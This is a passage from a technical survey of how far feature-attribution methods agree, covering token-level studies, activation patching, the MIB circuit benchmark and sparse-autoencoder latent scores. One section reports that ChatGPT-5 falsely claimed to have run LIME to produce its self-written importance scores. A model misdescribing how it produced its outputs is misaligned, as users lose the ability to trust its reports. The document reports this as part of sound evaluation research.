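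The Shapley formula uses the value of most combinations more than once. With two symptoms, a and b, the value of a alone counts towards a's score with a weight of ½ and towards b's with a weight of −½. These terms normally cancel in the total. But if the model is run again each time the value is needed, it might give 0.6 the first time and 0.4 the second. This leaves a difference of 0.1 in the total, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

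Naudot and colleagues restore it by caching, or storing and reusing the answer for each combination. Caching also cuts the number of model calls for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024. The stored answers are still random, though, so a new run with an empty cache could produce different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use.

The user can also collect several answers for each combination and average their values. This makes the scores steadier but doesn't restore completeness if the user draws new answers every time a combination comes up. Storing the averages would give both benefits but require more calls.

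A user who wants to explain only one particular answer may not need to sample. The target can be the log-probability of that answer, which is the same on every run if the model's computation is deterministic. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and the scores apply only to that answer, even if the model would often have given another.

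## How far do methods agree about input tokens?

Much of the evidence on agreement about tokens comes from small models trained between 2019 and 2024. These models are now dated, and they classify text rather than generate it. The earliest evidence comes from a dispute over attention weights.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers often displayed attention weights as coloured highlights over a text and treated them as an explanation of the output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested this assumption on a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time, in both directions. They argued that attention weights that explain an output should rank the tokens much as established attribution methods do, but found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based and leave-one-out scores. They also found that very different attention weights could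 lead to similar predictions, and concluded that attention is not an explanation of the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. As Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) summarise the reply in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, attention's value as an explanation depends on how one defines explanation and tests for it. For example, alternative weights are a serious problem if an explanation has to be the only possible one, but they matter less if one wants a workable account of how the model combined its inputs.

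The argument from low correlation also holds only if the other methods agree with each other, because otherwise attention can't agree with all of them. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked this with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two are versions of SHAP that build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and the transformer DistilBERT on five datasets, with three random seeds each, and compared the methods on 500 texts per seed. They used attention weights directly for the LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. Rollout combines the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the final layer.

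IMDb and SST-2 contain single texts, which are film reviews in IMDb and sentences from film reviews in SST-2. The other three datasets contain pairs of texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora it decides whether two questions are duplicates. The table averages Neely and colleagues' Kendall's tau figures over three groups of method pairs. "Related" means Integrated Gradients paired with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT paired with Deep-SHAP, and "other" means the remaining pairs that don't include attention.

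| Dataset | DistilBERT: attention | DistilBERT: other | DistilBERT: related | LSTM: attention | LSTM: other | LSTM: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| MNLI | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Quora | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| SNLI | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

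For single texts on the LSTM, attention agrees poorly with the other methods, while those methods agree well with one another. This fits what Jain and Wallace had found. On DistilBERT, attention agrees with the other methods at least as well as they agree with each other, if we leave out pairs of related methods. The remaining pairs have an average correlation of about 0.11, so two methods put two tokens in the same order around 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Low correlation is therefore no reason to single out attention on this model, and Neely and colleagues argued against using agreement to judge attention at all.

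Random sampling makes LIME and Grad-SHAP vary between runs, but it can't explain such low figures. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the same result on every run, and the tau between them on DistilBERT was still only 0.05 to 0.22. The choice of baseline may have contributed to the disagreement. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, and Bastings and colleagues had found that Integrated Gradients located planted tokens in BERT much less often with that baseline than with the mask token.

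Some of the disagreement concerns words that hardly matter. In one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01. Jukić and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation was clearly higher than tau, as expected if unimportant words were the main cause of disagreement. But Neely and colleagues report that Pearson's and Spearman's correlations gave similar results. Agreement between even closely related methods can also differ considerably between set-ups. For Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based SHAP, applied to DistilBERT on film reviews, Jukić and colleagues found a tau of 0.29, while Neely and colleagues found 0.50 for sentences and 0.55 for full reviews.

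### Six methods on news texts

For their text experiment, Krishna and colleagues used an LSTM that sorts news texts into four topics with 91% accuracy. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to 7,600 texts and compared the top 11 words under each method.

They describe the disagreement as severe on all six of their measures, but the figures are mixed. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. The four gradient methods had high rank correlations with one another. Integrated Gradients agreed least with the other three, but still more than it did with LIME or KernelSHAP. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words. Chance would give about 25%, since 11 is a quarter of the average text length, so the chance-corrected score is 0.48.

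The strongest evidence for severe disagreement is rank agreement, which was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But rank agreement only counts a word if it has exactly the same position in both lists, so these scores don't show that methods disagree on over 90% of the top features, as Krishna and colleagues concluded. For example, if two methods list the same 11 words, but the second moves the first's eleventh word to the top and keeps the other ten in order, every word changes position and rank agreement is 0.

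The same study's results for tabular data show a different pattern and are a poor guide to text. On a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But each method in one pair disagreed strongly with each method in the other. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.

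### How people settle conflicts

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for a neural network that predicted whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. Participants judged that the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers chose the examples to show various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is.

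When participants saw a conflict, they could choose either method or answer that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's general standing, such as the theory behind it or how recently its paper had appeared. Another third were based on intuition about the features, as when one participant objected that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". In a further 23%, the reason was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

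None of these reasons involves checking what the network does. Appealing to intuition only tests plausibility. Preferring well-known methods at least makes choices consistent, but it would lead to the same choice however badly the method suited the model.

Fourteen participants also said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five gave no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring how faithful each attribution was. Krishna and colleagues' finding that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people. It shows that trained users lacked a shared procedure in 2022, but the sample is too small to estimate how common each approach was.

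### Words or phrases

Two methods may point to the same phrase but pick different words in it. Kamp and colleagues examined this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using DistilBERT on sentence pairs and the same six attribution methods as in their earlier work on peaks. In 1,951 noun phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", the plain gradient selected the noun. Gradient × input selected the determiner in 899 of them. The two methods seldom selected both words.

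To compare phrases, Kamp and colleagues used software that divides each text into short, non-overlapping phrases. The average text had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases. A phrase counted as selected if the method selected at least one of its tokens. They set the number of selected tokens for each text by counting peaks, and compared the results with two kinds of random selection. In the table, 0.5 means two methods selected nothing in common, and 1 means they selected exactly the same units.

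| Unit | Methods with each other | Random selection of four tokens | Random selection of as many tokens as the methods selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Phrases | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Kamp and colleagues compare the first column with the second and find that agreement exceeds chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases, so phrases seem to help. But counting peaks selects more than four tokens for every method, which makes chance overlap more likely. The last column accounts for this by averaging the chance levels that Kamp and colleagues calculated for each method. Agreement exceeds this average by about 0.03 for both tokens and phrases, so phrases no longer have an advantage.

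Phrases may still help when every method selects exactly four tokens. Agreement over phrases was then only slightly lower than with peaks, by at most 0.07 for any pair of methods. The right comparison in this case is the chance level of 0.57.

Doubling these figures and subtracting 1 converts them to the Jaccard index, which averages 0.22 for tokens (0.15 by chance) and 0.38 for phrases (0.32 by chance). Agreement varied widely between pairs of methods. LIME and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that removes words in groups, had a Jaccard index of 0.56 for tokens and 0.64 for phrases. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients often agreed with other methods no more than randomly shuffled versions of their scores did. When Kamp and colleagues counted only peaks above the average positive score, all six methods did better than chance.

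Comparing methods by phrase can hide a real disagreement when it matters which word in the phrase each method selects. In "a terrible film", one method might select "terrible" and another "film". A phrase-level comparison would count this as agreement, even though only "terrible" explains a negative rating.

### Newer models

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods: SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out, gradient × input, and attention weights multiplied by their gradients. The classifier, DeBERTa-v3, is a transformer with about 400 million parameters that reads text but doesn't generate it. It received medical abstracts with descriptions of five disease categories and chose the category whose descriptions fitted best, without training on this task. The researchers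 used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the methods' top 20 tokens.

The methods agreed strongly in the four specific categories, such as tumours and heart disease, where the model correctly identified 75% to 86% of abstracts. They agreed much less in a general category of conditions without a clear location in the body, where the model identified only 6%. This suggests that users could treat disagreement between methods as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. But the comparison has only five categories, and only the general one is ambiguous. Its abstracts may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer distinctive medical terms for the methods to pick out.

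The methods in this comparison also explain slightly different quantities. Leave-one-out measures the change in the category's probability, while gradient × input uses the slope of the category's logit. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference. All five methods do explain the predicted category and keep the sign of each token's effect, so the comparison avoids the larger mismatch that raw attention weights would cause.

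*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between importance scores that text-generating models wrote themselves. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B decided whether two database records, such as two product listings, described the same thing, and in the same response scored the importance of every field in the records. The researchers used three prompts: one with plain instructions, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

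The three prompts often produced different rankings of the fields. For ChatGPT-5, Kendall's tau between prompts averaged about 0.6, which means two rankings put about 80% of pairs of fields in the same order. For Llama and Claude, tau was often between 0 and 0.5. These figures measure something between agreement and consistency. Each prompt asks for scores in the same way, but the model also makes its decision in that response, so asking for step-by-step reasoning could change what the decision depends on.

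It is doubtful that self-written scores come from an attribution method. When Teofili and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 how it had calculated its scores, it usually answered that it had run LIME, which requires running the model many times on altered inputs. Several of its answers described the numbers as illustrative placeholders. Llama's answers named different procedures for different records.

The study also tested whether scores for whole fields matched scores for the words in them. For self-written scores, the correlation was often close to zero. CERTA, a method that copies values from other records until the prediction changes, did only moderately better: its average tau was 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. Part of the mismatch may arise because the researchers averaged the word scores in each field, which lowers the score of a long field with one decisive word.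 Averaging also lowers the score of a word that the tokeniser splits into several pieces.

Teofili and colleagues also compared the faithfulness of self-written scores with that of CERTA and another removal-based method, LEMON. They removed the highest-scoring features in stages and calculated the area under the curve of the model's remaining performance, so lower values are better. CERTA and LEMON did better, staying below 0.1, while self-written scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. The test doesn't measure whether CERTA and LEMON would give a user the same top features.

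Other recent work on generative models measures faithfulness instead of agreement between methods. Shilpika and colleagues propose a score for how much a prompt token raises the probability of a particular response:

Aᵢ = log [ P(response given the full prompt) / P(response given the prompt without the value of token i) ]

To calculate the second probability, Shilpika and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary in position i and average the response's probability over them, weighting each token by the probability the model gives it in that context. This resembles leave-one-out, but it uses likely replacements instead of a gap or a fixed baseline. They compared the score with gradient × input, Grad-SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out and ReAGent, using seven prompts and six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Their score was usually better than these methods or close to them on four measures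 of faithfulness. This result is preliminary because the set of prompts is small. They don't report how far the methods' rankings of tokens agreed.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares its own gradient-based scores with gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. It removes the top-scoring tokens and measures how much the log-probability of the correct next token drops. Two of its scores don't depend on which next token is correct, but in most settings they matched or beat the methods that do.

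*XAI-Units* (2025) likewise scores each method separately, using a fine-tuned language model and a text dataset built for the test. The two best of the five methods were removing features one at a time and sampling Shapley values. The five methods ranked in the same order on two versions of the model. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports agreement between two annotators rather than between methods. The annotators classified the attribution results for a model's failures and agreed on 88.2% of cases after discussing their definitions.

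Faithfulness results give a little evidence about agreement. Comprehensiveness depends only on the order of the tokens, so if two methods get different results on the same text, they must have ranked its tokens differently. But two methods can also get the same result from different rankings. Suppose an answer depends equally on two separate facts in the prompt. One method could rank the first fact highest and another could rank the second highest. Removing either fact would lower the answer's probability by the same amount, so the methods would look equally faithful even though they shared none of their top tokens.

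### What agreement varies with

The most regular pattern is that methods agree when they share much of their calculation. In Neely and colleagues' tests on DistilBERT, pairs of related methods had an average tau of about 0.5, several times higher than other pairs. A shared theoretical goal did not ensure agreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their tau on DistilBERT was only 0.04 to 0.18.

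Broad labels such as "gradient method" and "perturbation method" are less reliable guides to agreement, and the studies conflict over which group agrees more. Krishna and colleagues found close agreement among gradient methods on news texts, with KernelSHAP furthest from the rest. Kamp and colleagues found the closest agreement between two perturbation methods, LIME and Partition SHAP. Neely and colleagues' results support neither grouping, since Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT agreed more with LIME than with DeepLIFT on three of the five datasets.

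These studies used different models, tasks, measures and versions of SHAP, so their conflicting results don't show that any of them is wrong. Noise may also have lowered KernelSHAP's agreement with other methods. Krishna and colleagues used 500 samples per text after checking that more made little difference, but Müller and colleagues had found KernelSHAP much less stable than LIME with 300 samples on texts of similar length. When Krishna and colleagues applied KernelSHAP and LIME to whole regions of images, usually only a few per image, the rank correlation was 0.90.

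The model had a large effect on agreement, even with the same data and methods. For IMDb reviews, the average tau of the other pairs fell from 0.66 on the LSTM to 0.11 on DistilBERT. Krishna and colleagues found that agreement on tabular data was similar or lower for a neural network than for logistic regression. Both results suggest that agreement falls as models become more complex, but we can't extrapolate from two small models to a model thousands of times larger.

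The effect of the task on agreement depends on the model. On the LSTM, the other pairs of methods agreed much better on tasks with a single text (0.66) than on tasks with two texts (0.22 to 0.36). On DistilBERT there was no such gap, and agreement was highest on MNLI, which has two texts.

Longer texts don't necessarily lower agreement. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement in text than in tables and suggested the number of features as the reason, but they also changed the model and the task. Neely and colleagues' two film-review datasets give a closer comparison, because both concern sentiment but one has full reviews and the other has single sentences. The other pairs of methods had almost the same average tau on both datasets, at 0.11 and 0.10 for DistilBERT and 0.66 on each for the LSTM.

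The result of comparing top features also depends on k, the number of features taken from each method. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues tried several values before choosing 20. With 5 or 10, a few dominant medical terms decided the result, and the overlap varied more between pairs of methods. With 50 or 100, the lists filled up with common function words, though the comparison between methods changed little. Chance overlap also differs between studies. Two random top-20 lists from a 200-token abstract would share 10% of their tokens on average, against 25% for Krishna and colleagues' top 11 words, so the same raw overlap would be stronger evidence of agreement for the top-20 lists.

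## How far do methods agree about a model's internal features?

Attribution methods can also score features inside a model, which may be attention heads, MLP blocks (the feedforward network in each layer), single neurons in those blocks, or latents. Comparisons of these scores often use the same baseline for every method, which is the features' values on a second, slightly altered prompt. This removes one reason that token scores differ between methods.

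### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is leave-one-out with an altered prompt as the baseline. Suppose a model reads "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Paul gave the ball to" and predicts "Anna". In the altered prompt, Anna gives the ball, so the answer is "Paul". The attribution target is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Paul". To score one attention head, a researcher runs the model on the altered prompt and stores the head's output, then runs it on the original prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own. If the target falls from 4 to 1, the head contributed 3.

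Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect of the replacement as

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Here, a is the feature's activation on the original prompt, a + δ is its activation on the altered one, and M is the target as a function of that activation. Replacing a feature that supports the answer makes Δ negative, so researchers often reverse the sign to get the score.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every feature. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, which is manageable, but Li and Subramani's autoencoders had 425,984 latents. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one backward pass:

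Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient at the original activation. The formula is the same as gradient × input, except that the baseline is the altered prompt instead of zero.

Like gradient × input, the estimate goes wrong when the slope changes along the way. Let M = a², and let the altered prompt raise a from 1 to 3. The target rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and the distance is 2, so attribution patching gives 4, half the true effect. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term:

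Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. In the example, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the total to the correct 8. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate also gives a warning signal. Here the ratio is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate.

Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the feature. When Zhang and Wang measured it for MLP neurons in three models, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Computing the second-order term for the whole network takes one more backward pass. For large replacements, Zhang and Wang split the path into steps and apply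 the correction at each one. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

### Testing a ranking by what it keeps

For most tasks, nobody knows which heads and blocks a model uses, so researchers test a ranking of them by its effects. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. Its tasks are completing sentences like the one about Anna and Paul, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt has a fixed altered version, so the replacements are the same for all methods.

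A method first ranks the features. The benchmark keeps the features at the top of the ranking, replaces all the others with their values on the altered prompt, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer. The features it keeps form a circuit, C, whose faithfulness is

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the altered prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every feature replaced. Suppose the difference is 4 for the full model and −2 with every feature replaced, where the other answer now has the higher logit. A circuit with a difference of 2.5 then has a faithfulness of (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.75. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If some features lower the difference, replacing them might raise it to 7, for a faithfulness of 1.5.

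Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, to avoid choosing a single size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1.

A random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25. A random half of the features usually can't do the task, so faithfulness stays near 0 up to that size. At 100% nothing has been replaced, so faithfulness is 1 by definition. The benchmark joins these two points with a straight line, and the area under it is 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. Every method gets this 0.25 regardless of its ranking. A CPR of 0.5 is therefore only 0.25 above that of a random ranking, and a method can fall below 0.25 only if some of its circuits have negative faithfulness.

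### Scores for heads, blocks, neurons and latents

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to compare a wide range of methods. Some, such as differentiable binary masking (DBM) and Node Pruning, learn a mask. The mask is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how far each feature keeps its own value or takes its value from the altered prompt. Training adjusts the mask so that the model keeps its original answer when only a few features keep their own values.

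Matryoshka Attribution, the study's own method, also learns a mask but picks a random circuit size at each training step. It uses the current scores to decide which features to keep at that size, then adjusts the scores to strengthen the original answer. This produces one ranking that should work for circuits of every size.

The table gives average CPR. The figures for heads and MLP blocks, which the benchmark ranks together, cover 12 combinations of model and task. Those for neurons and latents cover eight tasks on Llama-3.1-8B (four on subject–verb agreement and four on arithmetic), so the columns aren't comparable with one another.

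| Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| Activation patching, one feature at a time | 1.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 1.63 | not tested |
| Node Pruning | 1.35 | 2.85 | 1.74 |
| DBM | 1.48 | 4.76 | 2.12 |
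| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 6.22 | 5.83 |

For heads and blocks, gradient × input scored below 0.4 on eight of the 12 combinations, little better than a random order. Attribution patching is the same calculation, but a separate implementation, listed in the study as AtP, scored 0.77 to 0.95 on the ten combinations with results, so the details of the calculation matter. The number of steps along the path also matters for Integrated Gradients, which averaged 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. Someone who used five steps might conclude that Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP disagree about the model, when a finer approximation would give similar results.

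Researchers have adapted Integrated Gradients to internal features in two ways. One multiplies the average slope by the feature's total change between the two prompts. The other, called conductance, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step and sums the results. Only conductance follows from the original definition, but Arora and colleagues found that the two methods seem to agree strongly, and with five steps their average CPR was 0.82 and 0.83.

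Gradient × input did much better on smaller features. On the same eight Llama tasks, it averaged 0.66 for heads and blocks, while Integrated Gradients averaged 1.14. For neurons, gradient × input averaged 1.49 and Integrated Gradients 1.47. This is probably because replacing one neuron at one token changes the model much less than replacing a whole block, so the slope changes less.

### What a high CPR rewards

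Matryoshka Attribution has the highest CPR in every column, and a version that scores the connections between features leads the official leaderboard with 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. But its training objective is close to what CPR measures, which is the original answer's lead over its rival when the lower-ranked features are set to their altered values. Arora and colleagues also trained it with other objectives on ten tasks. With the usual objective, its average CPR for heads and blocks was 1.67. When they instead trained it to find circuits that match the full model, CPR fell to between 0.96 and 0.98, below the 1.17 that Integrated Gradients averaged on the same tasks. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from finding circuits in which the original answer leads by more than it does in the full model.

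CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, since those with less than a tenth of the features contribute only about a tenth of the area. Arora and colleagues therefore added compactness, the share of prompts for which the circuit still ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% of the features counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

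CPR and compactness can rank methods in opposite orders. For MLP neurons, DBM scores higher than Integrated Gradients on CPR (4.76 against 1.47) but lower on compactness (0.25 against 0.60). Matryoshka Attribution is close to Integrated Gradients on compactness, at 0.56.

The benchmark's second official measure is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. A lower CMD is better, and a faithfulness of 1.5 counts as the same size of error as 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find parts that help the model do a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does on that task, including parts that lower its performance.

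The difference matters for relevance patching (RelP), a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that treats attention weights and some other quantities as fixed during the backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on the benchmark's Llama tasks, where it had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second-best on the other two. In Arora and colleagues' comparison of heads and blocks, RelP's average CPR was 0.72, well below that of Integrated Gradients with ten steps. The two studies also compared RelP with different methods and used different settings, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason their results differ.

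### Where the rankings differ

Two methods can have the same CPR but different rankings, so Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. The rankings differed mainly on MLP blocks. Weak gradient methods ranked the attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did, but ranked the MLP blocks clearly differently. The stronger methods, including activation patching, AttnLRP, learned masks and a randomised version of Integrated Gradients, produced rankings similar to those of Matryoshka Attribution.

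A correlation over all features would have hidden much of this, because agreement on the heads would dominate the result. Only 12 of GPT-2 Small's 157 features are MLP blocks, as are 32 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,057. Yet a few misplaced blocks can ruin a small circuit, since a circuit with 1% of Llama's features contains about ten.

The resemblance between the stronger methods is real evidence of agreement, but the test partly selects for it. A method counts as strong if its top features preserve the answer when the rest take their altered values, which limits how different two strong rankings can be. Strong methods still disagree about individual features. On the sentence task with GPT-2, most methods gave similar ranks to the heads that earlier research had identified as important. One exception was head 6 in layer 9, which Matryoshka Attribution, AttnLRP and the learned masks scored highly,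 while Integrated Gradients and activation patching placed it among the lowest. The methods consistently ranked head 2 in layer 11 very low, contrary to the earlier research, which had described it as a backup for other heads.

Activation patching can rank features differently depending on the direction of the patch. The figure of 1.15 comes from putting a feature's altered value into a run on the original prompt. Restoring a feature's original value in a run on the altered prompt instead gave rankings with an average CPR of only 0.28, about the same as a random order.

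Removing a feature and restoring it can give different scores, as a two-feature model shows. Let the target be x · y, with both features equal to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Changing x to 0 in the original run lowers the target from 1 to 0, so x scores 1. Restoring x to 1 in the altered run leaves the target at 0 because y is still 0, so x scores 0. If either feature were enough by itself, x would score 0 when removed and 1 when restored. Both scores are correct, but they measure different quantities. When a task needs many features at once, restoring them one at a time may reveal very little.

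The choice of baseline also affects which methods do well. When Arora and colleagues repeated their tests with features set to zero instead of to their altered values, gradient methods that had done well before did much worse. AttnLRP was far ahead of the randomised Integrated Gradients, although the two had been almost level for heads and blocks.

The rankings of MLP neurons were also checked against earlier experiments, which had identified neurons in layer 18 of Llama that help compute the answers to the four arithmetic tasks. Integrated Gradients and Matryoshka Attribution ranked these neurons highly. DBM and Node Pruning found them no more often than chance, although both had higher CPR than Integrated Gradients. With one setting of the training algorithm, Matryoshka Attribution also did no better than chance.

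### Watching a latent and changing it

All the scores so far are interventional, meaning that they measure or estimate how the output responds to a change in a feature. Researchers also often choose latents by an observational score, which measures how a latent's activity varies with a behaviour when nobody has changed the latent. For example, a latent gets a high score for correctness if it is more active on prompts that the model answers correctly.

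Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two kinds of score on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and languages, giving antonyms, and simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent with the highest observational score barely changed this probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

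For the main comparison, a linear probe turns the observational evidence into a prediction. It fits a straight line to the model's output (the log-probability of the answer) as a function of how strongly the activation at the last token points in the latent's direction. The slope predicts how much the output should change under steering, which means pushing the activation in that direction. The interventional score is the average gradient in the same direction, as in attribution patching.

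The table gives results for latents selected by an observational importance test. The ratio is the size of the interventional score divided by the size of the probe's slope. The last two columns give the share of cases in which each prediction had the same sign as the real effect of a different intervention, setting one latent to zero.

| Model | Pairs of latent and task | Median ratio | Gradient has correct sign | Probe has correct sign |
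|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

If the probe predicts that steering will raise the output by 1, the gradient typically predicts a change with a magnitude of about 0.03 to 0.05. In tests with small steering steps, the gradient's predictions matched the measured changes almost exactly. This is a weak test, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. Setting a latent to zero is a harder test, and the gradient still predicted the sign of the resulting change at least 91% of the time.

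The probe's sign results look worse than guessing because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong. The probe makes such predictions because it reads only the last token. If a latent is active on "Turkey" but not on the last token, "speak", setting it to zero everywhere changes the activation at "Turkey", and attention can carry the effect to the end of the sentence. The latent is already zero at the last token, so the probe predicts no change, however large the real effect is. For GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the pairs, even though the interventional score was not negligible. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

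The two kinds of score differed in scale and also ranked different latents first, so the choice between them matters even to someone who only wants a ranking. Guo and colleagues checked which latent in each group of candidates had the largest effect when steered at its maximum observed activation. The interventional score ranked that latent first in 16 of 28 groups, the observational importance test in three, and the size of the probe's slope in one.

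### Three terms in the gap

Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the two predictions is exactly

probe's prediction − interventional score = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

Each of their examples isolates one of the terms:

| Term | Values across prompts | Output | Change | Probe's prediction | Interventional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
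| Omitted variable | H = (X, X) | Second value | Add 1 to the first value | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual arises when the output is curved. For example, the curve x³ passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) with a slope of 3 at both points, but the straight line between them has a slope of 1. The probe measures the difference between prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt.

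In the omitted-variable example, H = (X, X) means that two activations are always equal, though their shared value varies between prompts. The output depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation still fits the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, because the second rises whenever the first does. Raising only the first doesn't change the output, so its interventional score is 0. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the two activations would be equal in those too.

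Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size or sign. In their data, almost all of a typical steering change lay in such directions, because they compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, and each such group had at most eleven prompts. The gradient avoids this problem because it is calculated from the network's own computation, which also determines the response to activations that no prompt has produced.

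The edit–gradient covariance arises when the size of the change varies between prompts. Setting a latent to zero is a large change where the latent is very active and no change where it is inactive. If the output is also most sensitive where the latent is most active, multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer. Steering makes the same change on every prompt, so this covariance is zero. For steering, the median size of the Stein residual was 58% to 92% of the probe's slope, and that of the omitted-variable term was 41% to 59%.

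### Large changes

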